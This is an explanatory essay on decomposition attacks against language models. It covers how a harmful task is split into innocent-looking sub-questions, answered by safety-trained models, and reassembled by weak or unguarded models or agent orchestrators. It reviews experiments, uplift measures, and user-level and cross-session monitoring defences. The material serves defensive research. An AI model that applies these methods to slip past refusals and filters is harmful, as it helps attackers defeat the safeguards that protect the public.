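# Whether AI agents remove the need for human skill in reassembling divided harmful tasks

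## Dividing a harmful task and the problem of putting it back together

In a decomposition attack, an attacker divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless, has one or more AI models answer the parts, and combines the answers. Researchers described the idea for language models in 2023. By November 2025, the operators of an espionage campaign had used it, splitting their work into separate sub-tasks for an AI agent (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026).

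After getting answers to the separate pieces of a harmful task, an attacker must still combine them into a result that achieves the original task. This step, called recomposition, takes its own skill. If only an expert can do it, the attack is of little use to anyone else, a limit known as the recomposition bottleneck. That limit may not last, because programs built around language models now plan work, assign the pieces and assemble the results.

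### Why a model judges one request at a time

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Both safeguards rely mainly on the text they process. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves or their intentions. It therefore tells Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the response that works best across all of them. Claude should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if only one sender in a million means harm. If the answer to a question is useful and freely available, Claude should give it, even though a few senders will misuse it.

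If a thousand people ask how to size an electric motor, nearly all of them have an ordinary purpose, so the sensible policy is to answer, even if one is an attacker who needs the answer for part of a harmful task. Anthropic suggests that thinking in policies can also help Claude when users split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming chunks. That seems right when a chunk is unusual, but the approach helps much less when the chunk is commonplace, and less still when the attacker sends the chunks to separate conversations or to different companies' models. A provider can look for patterns across a customer's conversations only if it can trace them all to that customer.

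### From the task to the parts and back

Call the original task X. The attacker turns X into a set of sub-tasks {Xᵢ}, obtains an answer Yᵢ to each, and joins the answers into a final result Y:

X → {Xᵢ} → {Yᵢ} → Y

The answering model handles the middle step. It is usually strong and safety-trained, and it receives only one Xᵢ at a time. The composer, a person or another model, performs the last step, which requires knowing what X was.

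To illustrate the difficulty with a harmless task, let X be building a two-kilogram robot that drives across a room and stops before it hits the wall, and suppose the builder may ask for help but may never mention a robot. Integration skill, which recomposition requires, then comes down to four jobs.

To plan the parts, the builder asks which battery runs a small device for an hour, which motors move a two-kilogram platform at one metre per second, and which sensor measures the distance to a wall. Each question must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the others. To write them, the builder already needs a rough idea of the finished machine. Without one, a beginner might ask three questions about wheels and none about sensing.

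Even with three good answers, the builder has to fill gaps before there is a working robot. It still needs a controller to read the sensor and switch the motors, a program for the controller, and a driver circuit, because a controller's pins supply far too little current to turn a motor. The builder did not ask about any of these, and nothing in the answers points to the omission, since each is complete as a reply to its own question.

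**Reconciling answers.** The builder has separate answers that call for a 7.4-volt battery pack, 12-volt motors and a 5-volt sensor. Each answer is correct on its own, but the parts do not fit together. The builder can change the motors, enlarge the pack or add converters, but a larger pack weighs more, so the builder would have to reconsider the motors. Sometimes one answer is simply wrong, and the builder must work out which.

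**Testing the result.** The assembled robot hits the wall. It is programmed to stop when the wall is ten centimetres away, but its sensor takes only ten readings a second. At one metre per second, the robot travels ten centimetres between readings and then needs more distance to brake. None of the separate answers contains this fault. Finding it requires running the robot, recognising the failure and tracing its cause, and the builder may then have to plan new questions. How hard this is depends on the task. A program can run software and read the error message, but the robot has to be tested in a physical space.

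### Information leaking through permitted answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack and first stated its limit in *LLM Censorship*. They argued that no filter on individual outputs can keep a determined user from forbidden content, because complex content is made of simpler pieces. They wrote a forbidden text w as w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}), where each e is an expression the model may produce and S is the structure that arranges them. A filter can check every e but not S, because the user can request each piece in a fresh conversation. They named the method a mosaic prompt and pointed to a forerunner in Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots, all bound by rules against harming people, carry out innocent-looking steps that together poison someone.

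Glukhov and colleagues qualified their general argument by noting that the user has to know S and which permitted questions will produce the pieces. For example, a model that will output single letters supplies every component of every forbidden text, but this doesn't help the user, who must already have the text to arrange the letters. The robot example lies somewhere between that extreme and a single complete answer. The more finely someone divides a task, the more innocent each part can look, and the more of the real content may end up in S. The 2023 paper also left open the possibilities that a user might get S from the model itself and that a software tool receiving the outputs might combine them where the user could not.

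In the follow-up paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), Glukhov, Han and colleagues replaced the human with an adversarial model that carries out the whole procedure in rounds. In each round, the model writes a batch of self-contained sub-questions, sends them through the filters to a victim model, extracts the relevant parts of each reply, and adds them to a store of questions and answers that it uses to write the next batch. After the last round, it answers the original question from everything it has collected. Of the four jobs, the model does the planning, can fill gaps because later rounds build on earlier ones, and leaves all the reconciling to the final step, but it has no step for testing.

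Glukhov and colleagues also define a successful attack differently. Most safety tests assume a "security adversary", who wins by forcing the victim model to produce a forbidden output. Their "inferential adversary" wins by learning something forbidden from outputs that may all be acceptable. They measure this learning as leakage, p₁ × log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the adversary assigns to the correct answer before and after the attack. The formula multiplies by p₁ because the logarithm alone would give a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same score as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the full formula gives them scores of about 0.02 and 1.98.

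They tested this on 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security that a safety filter would have flagged if asked directly. Small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, questioned victim models with around 70 billion parameters. Decomposition moved the small models' beliefs further towards the right answers than an established jailbreaking method did. This is good evidence that information leaks, but weak evidence about joining the pieces, because the options in a multiple-choice test already include the correct answer.

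### Who stands to gain

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, approached the problem from the attacker's side. Their attacker has a set of models to choose from. At each turn the attacker looks at everything so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attacker wins if an output passes a yes-or-no test for the malicious property, and loses after a fixed number of failed turns. Combining models pays when their strengths differ. A guarded frontier model can do the parts that are hard but benign, and a weaker unguarded one the parts that are malicious but easy. (The yes-or-no test comes free in this set-up. A real attacker has to supply it, and for some tasks it may be the most expensive of the four jobs.)

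The set-up makes sense only if the attacker is limited in some way. Someone who can already produce the malicious output could trivially "misuse" any model by having it copy that output. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which the attacker is limited. In the first, the misuse has to be automated, so a human must fix a strategy in advance and cannot step in case by case. In the second, the models are superhuman and no person could produce the output alone. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

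So an attacker who could have produced the result alone gains nothing from the combination, at least for a single result. If they want ten thousand results, automation can save them time. Since the user must also know S, a decomposition attack by hand is worth the trouble for people who know enough to plan the parts and assemble the answers, but not enough to write the answers themselves. People who know less could collect correct answers but would be unable to assemble them. This recomposition bottleneck sets the minimum skill an attacker needs, and a program that assembled the answers would lower it.

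### Programs that could do the joining

Such a program is an agent scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to plan, act and check. In many scaffolds, one model, the orchestrator, plans the work, sends parts to other models and integrates their replies. This design is ordinary. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a published recipe for developers, describes a central model that analyses each task as it arrives, decides which sub-tasks would be most useful, delegates them and combines the results. Its stated use is for jobs where nobody can predict the best sub-tasks, which is the robot-builder's planning problem.

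The orchestrator has to know the harmful task, so a model with strong safeguards may refuse the role. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore models an attacker who shows the strong model only benign-looking sub-tasks and puts together the final answer with a weak model that has no safeguards and runs on the attacker's own machine. Much of the case that reassembly will remain a bottleneck rests on the idea that an attacker may have to give this step to the weakest model, while a legitimate developer would give it to the strongest.

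### Measuring what the attacker gains

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success over what the attacker could achieve without the model in question. Brown and colleagues define it for a set of malicious tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of the tasks that the attack completes correctly and r_weak is the share that the weak unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the weak model alone manages 20 tasks in 100 and the attack manages 55, the uplift is 35 percentage points. On an easier set the figures might be 90 and 92. The attack then succeeds far more often and the uplift is 2 points.

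This is why the choice of tasks matters so much. According to Brown and colleagues, web searches and open-weight models without safeguards can solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests, which leaves a stronger model almost nothing to add. They therefore kept only questions that weak models get wrong, a safety-trained model refuses, and strong models that don't refuse can answer. Kothamasu and colleagues similarly require the original tasks in their agent benchmark to be too hard for a weak unaligned agent, since otherwise nobody would need to divide them.

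Uplift also depends on the baseline, which rises whenever a better open-weight model appears, so uplift can shrink while the attacker's total success grows. Brown and colleagues propose that a weak unguarded model can serve as a cheap and imperfect substitute for a non-expert, but such a model may know more facts than a novice does and cannot do physical work. It is also unfair to compare a model asked once with a program that makes a dozen calls. A fairer control has the weak model run the same loop with itself as the answering model, as Jones and colleagues did.

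A high rate of answered parts does not show uplift. The robot-builder got answers to all three questions but still had no robot. An answering model may reply to every Xᵢ even though the weak model could have replied just as well, the parts leave out something essential, or the composer cannot fit the replies together. Kothamasu and colleagues had three safety classifiers judge each sub-task in their benchmark in isolation, and the classifiers labelled roughly 97 percent of the sub-tasks benign. The figure shows how poorly filters do on isolated parts, but by itself it does not show whether anyone can use the answers. Answers are necessary for the attack, and a refused part can make it fail, but the test of uplift is Y.

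Even a large uplift only partly shows whether the bottleneck remains, because the formula compares the attack with a weak model rather than a skilled person. The bottleneck erodes when a program can replace that person without much loss of success at the whole task. Suppose that, with the same tasks and the same answering model, an expert composer reaches Y in 60 cases out of 100 and a novice in 10. The gap of 50 is the size of the bottleneck. A program that reaches Y in 55 cases nearly removes the bottleneck for those tasks, and one that reaches it in 15 barely reduces it, although both show positive uplift over a weak model that scores 5. The comparison is informative only if the tasks require all four jobs. If a task comes with its parts already planned, or with a judge that reports whether the result works, a program can match the expert without doing the work that required one.

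## Experiments in which a program splits the task and joins the answers

Several research groups have built programs that run a decomposition attack without a person joining the answers. None of the groups gave the same answers to an expert and a novice for comparison, so their results do not measure the recomposition bottleneck directly. The results do show how well weak models joined answers at the time, and how much joining each test required.

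### A split that a person finds once

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments in April and May 2024. Their strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable, and most of their weak ones were open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Far better models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates are out of date, but later experiments still use the same basic design.

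The experiments divided tasks in two ways. In manual decomposition, a person studies a type of task, finds how to split it into a hard but harmless piece and an easy but harmful one, and writes a single plan that the program applies to every case. In automated decomposition, a weak model proposes smaller tasks for each case.

The main test of manual decomposition used computer programs that do a stated job but contain a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. Under the human plan, a strong model wrote a program without the flaw and a weak model then altered it to add one. Similarly, a beginner in French who could not translate a letter might still be able to change the meeting date in a professional's translation, because that only requires finding and editing one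 line.

The table gives the percentage of cases that succeeded. In the middle column, the weak model carried out both steps of the plan itself.

| Weak model | Asked directly | Both steps itself | Editing Claude 3 Opus's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

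In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B's success rate rose to 43 percent when it was combined with Opus, though neither model exceeded about 3 percent alone. Opus failed alone because it refused, while Llama mostly lacked the skill. When Llama did both steps itself, it refused only 3 percent of the time but still almost never produced a working result.

The other rows show smaller gains. The conference version's plain-language summary describes combinations as sometimes doing ten times better, which fits Llama 2 70B but not the Mistral models, which succeeded alone in about a quarter of cases. The uplift from Opus, compared with asking the weak model directly, is 41 points for Llama 2 70B, 25 for Mistral 7B and 6 for Mixtral. Each Mixtral figure has an error bar of about two and a half points. With Haiku in place of Opus, Mixtral did no better than alone.

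The last column also compares composers, because every weak model started from Opus's solutions to the same 100 problems. The two smaller Llamas often refused to make the edit, which accounts for much of their failure. The other three rarely refused, but their success rates ranged from 31 to 50 percent, with the small Mistral 7B ahead of two larger models. Success therefore depended heavily on which model did the joining, even when joining meant editing one finished program.

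The composer needed only a small share of integration skill. A person had already done the planning, once for all 300 cases. The composer received only one answer, so it had nothing to reconcile, and it had few gaps to fill because that answer was a whole program. The experiment shows that a weak model can finish a job when a person has made the last step easy. It provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can see such a split.

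### Related tasks that a weak model proposes

For those tasks, Jones and colleagues used automated decomposition. The weak model reads the harmful task and writes three harmless tasks that resemble it. A strong model solves all three, and the weak model is then given the solutions and attempts the original task.

If the task is to write the robot's control program, the weak model might propose a program that prints a distance sensor's readings, one that gradually slows a desk fan, and one that sounds a buzzer when a door opens. The strong model writes these programs, and the weak model consults them while writing the robot's.

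The composer writes the robot's program from scratch, borrowing what it can from the good examples. None of the three examples is itself a piece of the program, although the method is called decomposition. This makes planning mistakes less harmful, because a badly chosen example wastes a request but leaves no gap in the program. It also means that the composer must work out how an example about a fan that slows down applies to a robot that stops.

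Jones and colleagues tried this on 130 hacking tasks written by Claude 3 Opus, each achievable with a single script. Mixtral, the best of the single weak models, completed 14 tasks (11 percent) alone and 28 (22 percent) with Opus's solutions to the related tasks. Mistral 7B went from 3 tasks to 7. Both models almost never refused, so they failed because they lacked ability. When Mixtral solved the related tasks itself, it did slightly worse than when it attempted the hacking tasks directly, so the gain came from what Opus wrote. Even the best pairing failed at nearly four in five tasks.

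They also tested the Claude models as the composer. Given the original task and the reference solutions, Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96 percent of the time and succeeded on at most one of the 130 tasks. Haiku refused about half the time and succeeded on 13 percent with Opus's help. In 2024, then, the models best able to join the answers mostly refused, so an attacker had to rely on a weaker one.

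In a further experiment, Mistral 7B had to write tweets that would turn particular people against a politician, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, simulated those people's reactions. Mistral 7B succeeded with 47 percent of its tweets when asked directly, 68 percent when it first solved three related tasks itself, and 72 percent when Opus, the stronger model, solved them. Most of the improvement came from working through related tasks, and using Opus added about four points. Without the 68 percent result, a reader would attribute the whole improvement to combining the models. In a harder version, where each tweet had to work on two people at once, the figures were 18, 25 and 34 percent, so Opus supplied about half the gain.

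### Who decides that the result works

GPT-4 also judged the results of both programming experiments. It read each program and answered yes or no to whether the program did its job and, in the first experiment, whether it contained the flaw. The 43 and 22 percent figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 judged a program successful from reading it, and a program that looks right can still crash when run.

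Jones and colleagues chose this method because experts would otherwise have had to label 12,000 outputs, and they mention that some of their own team struggled to judge correctness without a model's help. They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and combinations about equally, since the same weak model writes the final version in both cases. This argument is only partly convincing, because a weak model that has read three professional scripts may write something that looks more professional, and a judge can mistake polish for correctness. The experiments cannot rule out this bias in favour of the combinations.

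A test judged by people gives some evidence that combining models helps. An image generator with safeguards made ordinary pictures, and a weaker model edited them into explicit ones. The team labelled the images in shuffled order without knowing how each had been made. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the combination succeeded 30 percent of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 2 percent. The advantage therefore does not depend entirely on GPT-4's grading, though this test shows little about whether the scripts would run.

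The choice of judge matters to the bottleneck because testing the result is one of the composer's jobs. In these experiments, the judge assessed the result only after the attack had finished, and the composer never received the verdict. An unskilled attacker given the best pairing's 130 scripts would have 28 that work, if the judge was right, but wouldn't know which. Someone who could test and repair the scripts would gain much more from them.

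### One model in three roles

In *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, Srivastav and Zhang (2025) used a design with more of the usual components of an agent system. They built it with CrewAI, a free toolkit for coordinating agents. After a person types the request, the system needs no further human input. A decomposer divides the request into sub-questions, an answerer takes them one at a time, and a combiner receives the original request along with all the answers and writes the final response.

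They tested it on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, with six models that included GPT-3.5-Turbo and several small open-weight ones. Asked directly, the models complied with 4 to 26 percent of the requests. With the three agents, the success rate was 78 to 95 percent and varied by only a few points over five runs. Taken alone, these results suggest that a program can reliably join the answers.

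The numbers are much weaker evidence than they look because success was defined so broadly. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, judged each response and was instructed to count as a success anything that addressed the request in any way, including as fiction or an educational explanation. Only a refusal or completely unrelated text counted as failure. A vague, incomplete or unworkable answer therefore scored the same as an accurate and useful one. Srivastav and Zhang checked a small subset by hand for consistency and acknowledge that this falls short of full validation.

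It also doesn't show whether the combiner used the answers. Srivastav and Zhang say that in one of their examples the combiner reinterpreted harmless material as a harmful whole, rather than stringing the sub-answers together or paraphrasing them. In that case the harmful content came from the combiner, and the sub-answers may have done little more than make the model less likely to refuse. Giving the combiner irrelevant answers, or none, under otherwise identical instructions would test this, but Srivastav and Zhang compared the method only with direct requests and other ways of getting past refusals.

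They used one model in every role so that nobody could attribute the effect to an unguarded model somewhere in the chain. That is a sensible control for a study of refusals, but for a study of uplift it means that no stronger model contributes anything. The same model could presumably have written whatever the combiner wrote if it had not refused, and the owner of an open-weight model can remove its safety training anyway.

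The experiment does show that the composer can't be relied on to refuse. These six models usually agreed to write the final response, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus had almost always declined. Srivastav and Zhang acknowledge that a better-aligned model might recognise and reject a harmful synthesis, in which case the attack would fail however well the agents cooperated. They also report that some versions of Llama got stuck deliberating in an endless loop and never produced an answer.

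### Questions with an answer key

Brown and colleagues avoided the problem of the judge by using multiple-choice questions in their benchmark, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidate questions about biology in three rounds, and only 50 passed the filters for difficulty and refusal.

The attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both to split the task and to join the answers. Qwen read the original question and its options and wrote up to twelve self-contained questions. The strong model answered them, and Qwen then reread the original along with those answers and chose an option.

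To answer a harmless question, such as whether aluminium, lead, tin or zinc melts at the lowest temperature, the splitter sends a separate request for each metal's melting point. The replies are about 660, 327, 232 and 420 degrees Celsius, and the composer picks tin because it has the smallest number. The benchmark's questions are much harder, but the composer's output has the same form, a single letter.

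| Who does what | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers the original question directly | 1.3 |
| Random guessing among four options | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B splits, answers and composes | 28 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B splits and composes, GPT-5 answers the parts | 45.3 |
| The same, with a specially trained splitter | 50.6 |

GPT-5 scored 1.3 percent on direct questions because it refused nearly all of them, and refusals count as wrong answers. The rise to 45.3 percent therefore shows how completely the attack got around the refusals, but it overstates what the attacker gained, because guessing without GPT-5 would score about 25 percent. The fairest baseline is the roughly 30 percent that Qwen scores when it runs the whole procedure by itself. GPT-5's answers add about 15 points to that, or 20 with the trained splitter. This gain is substantial, but it is less than half the rise from 1.3 percent.

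Brown and colleagues then looked at where the gain comes from. With a different pair, the open-weight Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one, accuracy rose with the number of parts. It barely rose when Qwen answered its own questions, from 28 percent with three parts to 30 percent with twelve, with a high of 33 percent at nine. Extra questions therefore help when a stronger model answers them.

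They also trained Qwen to split tasks, using 700 exam questions that a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had divided into parts. Because the questions were harmless, o3-mini's safeguards did not block this work. When GPT-5 answered the parts, the training raised the score from 45.3 to 50.6 percent. The score did not improve when Qwen also answered the parts, so the training had made Qwen better at choosing what to ask without noticeably increasing its knowledge.

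This is direct evidence that a small model can learn some planning, the first of the four jobs in integration skill, from ordinary examples. The training took forty minutes on eight data-centre processors. The gain is modest, at two or three more correct answers on a set of 50 questions (five points). The planning is also easy, because the splitter sees the options and can ask about each in turn, which a person who needs a working robot cannot do.

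In another control, Brown and colleagues ran the attack on an older set of questions about hazardous subjects, which Glukhov and colleagues had also used and which strong models answer when asked directly. Decomposition scored lower than asking directly. Information was lost either because the parts did not cover what mattered or because the weak model used the replies poorly when choosing the final answer. Mistral 7B and Mixtral had likewise lost about eight points on the flawed-program task when they divided the work and did both steps themselves. Dividing the task therefore gives a worse result when an attacker could get a direct answer, and helps only when the strong model refuses the whole task but answers the parts.

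On the biology questions, the trained version beat established jailbreaking methods against GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 with the same limit of twelve requests. Gains were generally smaller on a companion set of 15 computer-security questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with. Brown and colleagues also repeated the biology test with stronger open-weight models in place of Qwen, and most of those pairings also showed gains.

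### How much joining a multiple-choice question requires

Guessing inflates all of the scores, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose the composer knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 1)/3

For Qwen with GPT-5's answers, s is 0.453, which gives a k of 0.27. With the trained splitter, k is 0.34. For Qwen working alone, s is about 0.30 and k is 0.07. By this estimate, the full attack settled about 17 of the 50 questions, and Qwen alone settled three or four. The estimate is crude because a composer with partial knowledge can rule out one or two options and guess between the others, but it reflects how often the program joined the answers successfully better than the raw score does.

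The composer may choose correctly while joining very little. A missing fact matters less when the right answer is already among the options, because the composer can often choose without it. If two replies conflict, it only needs to decide which option they support on balance, and it has nothing to test.

A beginner who has to pick which of four finished designs will stop the robot before it hits the wall has one chance in four of guessing correctly, and a fair chance with a few facts about sensors and braking distances. The same facts help a beginner who has to build a robot that stops, but this beginner must also discover that a driver circuit is missing, choose parts that fit together, build the machine and find out why it crashes. Someone can therefore score high on multiple-choice questions about designs and still fail completely at building one, which is where the bottleneck would be.

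The wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Even with its trained splitter, the program got about half the questions wrong, and the overall score does not show why. The splitter may have left out a necessary sub-question, GPT-5 may have answered one badly or refused it, or Qwen may have had everything it needed and failed to put it together. To isolate the last of these, which is the only failure of joining, a researcher could save the replies and give the same set to Qwen and to a biologist. If both scored about the same, better joining would not help, because the replies would be the limit.

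The comparison of composers on the flawed programs comes closest to this, but it involved no people and the task was a single edit. When Brown and colleagues substituted stronger models, they changed the splitter and the composer together, so their result is less informative about joining.

The experiments support the narrow conclusion that a small model, without human help, can use a strong model's separate answers to make better choices than it would alone. A multiple-choice test can't measure whether the small model can turn those answers into a finished piece of work.

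### Monitoring users instead of single requests

Brown and colleagues also measured how much the strong model's provider can learn from the parts, which are all it sees of the attack.

They report the results as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a widely used open safety filter, reached 0.71 on jailbreaking prompts and 0.60 on the parts of decomposition attacks. After further training on examples of both attacks, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaking prompts and 0.76 on the parts. The parts were harder to detect even after this training, as one would expect if many of them are ordinary questions.

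Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that assesses users. It scores each request for suspicion, keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, even from separate conversations, and has a language model read them together whenever a new one arrives. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for the collection. With the smaller trained filter, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was better at recognising that several innocent questions serve one purpose, which is itself a kind of joining.

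When one request in a hundred is harmful, more than four in five of the monitor's alarms will be false if an operator sets it to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases. Judging requests one at a time is far worse at that ratio, with more than 98 percent of alarms false. A company could hardly cut off customers automatically on the monitor's evidence, but it might use the alarms to decide which accounts to examine more closely.

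Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does not need to trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. It groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive, and once a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model examines its most suspicious requests together. This can work because requests that serve one objective tend to contain signs of that objective. To test the monitor, they built an attack in which a weak orchestrator model directed stronger agents. The attack could solve hard security exercises that the orchestrator could not solve alone.

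The researchers hid these attacks in ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught between 81 and 87 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2 to 3 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 75 percent with a similar error rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66 percent and the monitor 55 percent, with errors in about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. About 99 percent of requests passed through with almost no added delay. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of either test, and the advantage of grouping narrowed as the harmless traffic grew.

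## How results change with stronger models

The effect of a stronger model on the success of decomposition attacks depends on whether it plans the parts, answers them or joins the answers. In many experiments the same weak model does both the planning and the joining, so replacing it changes two jobs at once. Only strengthening the model that joins the answers directly affects the recomposition bottleneck, although better answers or better-chosen parts can leave that model with less to do.

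### Better answers to the parts

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, worked out mathematically what happens when only the answering model improves. They compare a real model with an ideal one that has learned its training data perfectly. The ideal model's answers to a question q follow the reference distribution P*(x | q), where x is a whole answer. The real model's answers follow its own distribution, Pₙ(x | q), where n stands for the model's size. The excess loss Δₙ measures how far apart the two are:

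Δₙ = average of [log P*(x | q) − log Pₙ(x | q)]

The average runs over questions an attacker may ask and over answers drawn from the reference distribution. It is zero if the real model matches the ideal one, and it grows as the real model assigns less probability to the ideal model's answers.

The attacker asks k questions in separate conversations and passes the answers to a composer. Let Rₙ be the probability that the joined result is forbidden when the real model answers, and R* the same probability when the answers come from the reference distribution. Liao and colleagues prove that

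|Rₙ − R*| ≤ √(kΔₙ/2)

The proof has three steps. First, excess loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the divergences of the k answers add up to kΔₙ because the conversations are separate. Second, passing both sets of answers through the same composer cannot increase the divergence, since the composer's only input is the answers. Third, Pinsker's inequality shows that if the divergence is D, the probability of any event, including a forbidden result, can differ by at most √(D/2).

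With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the reference risk is 0.60, the real model's risk must lie between 0.38 and 0.82. With an excess loss of 0.4, the limit is 1. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the theorem no longer restricts the real model's risk.

### Whether the loss is ever small enough

An excess loss of 0.4 is a strict requirement because it applies to the whole answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the losses on the tokens add up. For an answer of 100 tokens, a total of 0.4 allows only 0.004 per token, so the model must give each token only about 0.4 percent less probability than the ideal model does. The gap would have to be twenty times smaller to reach the limit of 0.22.

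This might be achievable for a one-word answer, such as the name of a metal, but it is hard to believe for a paragraph, because a paragraph can express the same facts in many ways and the loss counts every difference in wording, even those that do not matter to the composer. Liao and colleagues do not estimate Δₙ for any commercial model. For long answers, the theorem is best read as describing a mechanism, and it probably can't supply a useful number.

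Being a stronger model is also different from having lower loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss developers track during pretraining does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave safely. Two models with the same pretraining loss may therefore answer the parts of a divided task very differently. Teaching a model to refuse also deliberately makes its answers depart from its training data, which raises the excess loss in the theorem.

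A small excess loss means that the real model's risk is close to R*, which may be high or low. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, it does not mean that risk rises with scale. R* also depends on the composer. If the composer cannot combine even ideal answers, R* is close to zero, and the attack will probably fail even with a better answering model.

Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism on small networks trained from scratch. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to site WikiHow, had a language model break each set into supporting facts, and mixed the facts, but not the instructions, into ordinary web text for training. The networks had three layers and differed only in width, from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks gave the omitted instructions a higher probability.

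The control is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. According to the appendix, a second set of networks learned facts about 100 other instructions and was then given the same test. If so, the first set's advantage, which grew with width, shows that wider networks make more use of relevant facts. According to the main text, the control instructions had their own supporting facts in training. If so, part of the advantage could come from one set of instructions being easier. Under either description, the network that learned the facts also combined them, with no separate composer, so the test gives some evidence about combining facts as well as answering.

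### Six hundred goals and one fixed composer

In their larger experiment, Liao and colleagues changed only the answering model. They used 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 fields. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed planned five questions for each goal and then combined the answers. The answering models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, three sizes of Google's Gemma3, DeepSeek-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

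The composer was instructed to use only the answers it received, add no knowledge of its own and leave any conflicts unresolved. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the answers, but it rules out filling gaps and reconciling answers, which are two of the four parts of integration skill. No one tested whether the results worked.

Four language models then acted as judges. For each goal, each judge compared the results from two answering models and chose the result that would give more practical help. A model won if at least three judges preferred its result. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to beat smaller ones.

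The judges could evidently tell a very small model's answers from a large model's, but their ranking of the strong models is much less reliable. When Qwen3-0.6B was compared with Qwen3-32B, all four judges agreed on a winner in 75 percent of cases. When Qwen3-32B was compared with GPT-5.2, all four agreed in only 20.5 percent. At least three agreed in 81 percent, but that would happen 62.5 percent of the time if the judges chose at random. Fleiss' kappa for this second comparison, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07.

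The judges also gave each result a separate score from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was, with 0 for a refusal. The average was 0.85 with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, 0.94 with Qwen3-8B, 0.96 with Qwen3-32B and 0.98 with GPT-5.2. The first score is surprisingly high for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The judges may have rewarded text that merely sounded useful, or the composer, which is more than twenty times as large, may have drawn on its own knowledge despite its instructions. Liao and colleagues did not test the composer without any answers, and they note that neither set of scores measures what the attack adds to a direct request.

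Outright refusals also limit how much a stronger answering model helps. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11 percent of the questions outright, the highest share of any model, and did worse than several smaller models that refused less. GPT-5.2 refused less than 2 percent of the questions outright, but in 19 percent of its replies it declined part of the request and still gave relevant information. In one example, it declined to help with a deceptive public message but explained what makes a legitimate one credible. A partial refusal like this can give a composer the information it needs.

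Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern on their multiple-choice biology questions. With Qwen2.5-7B planning and joining, the attack reached 68 percent when GPT-4o answered the parts and 45 percent when the newer GPT-5 did. GPT-5 answered only 48 percent of the parts. Improving an answering model's knowledge helps the attack, while improving its safeguards hinders it, so a newer model may be less useful to an attacker than the one it replaced.

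### Finding the other questions

Liao and colleagues also propose a defence against attacks that use separate conversations. The provider keeps a bank of past questions. When a new question arrives, a small retrieval model finds the stored questions most likely to serve the same task, and a second language model judges from the whole group whether the task is harmful.

Ordinary retrieval models match questions by meaning, which works poorly here because questions from the same task can differ in meaning. For example, someone building a robot may ask about a battery, a motor and a distance sensor. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a retriever with only 22 million parameters on pairs of questions from the same task, so that it would place such questions close together. On reworded test questions, its first ten results included 65 percent of the related questions, against 59 percent for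 the best of the larger models they tried.

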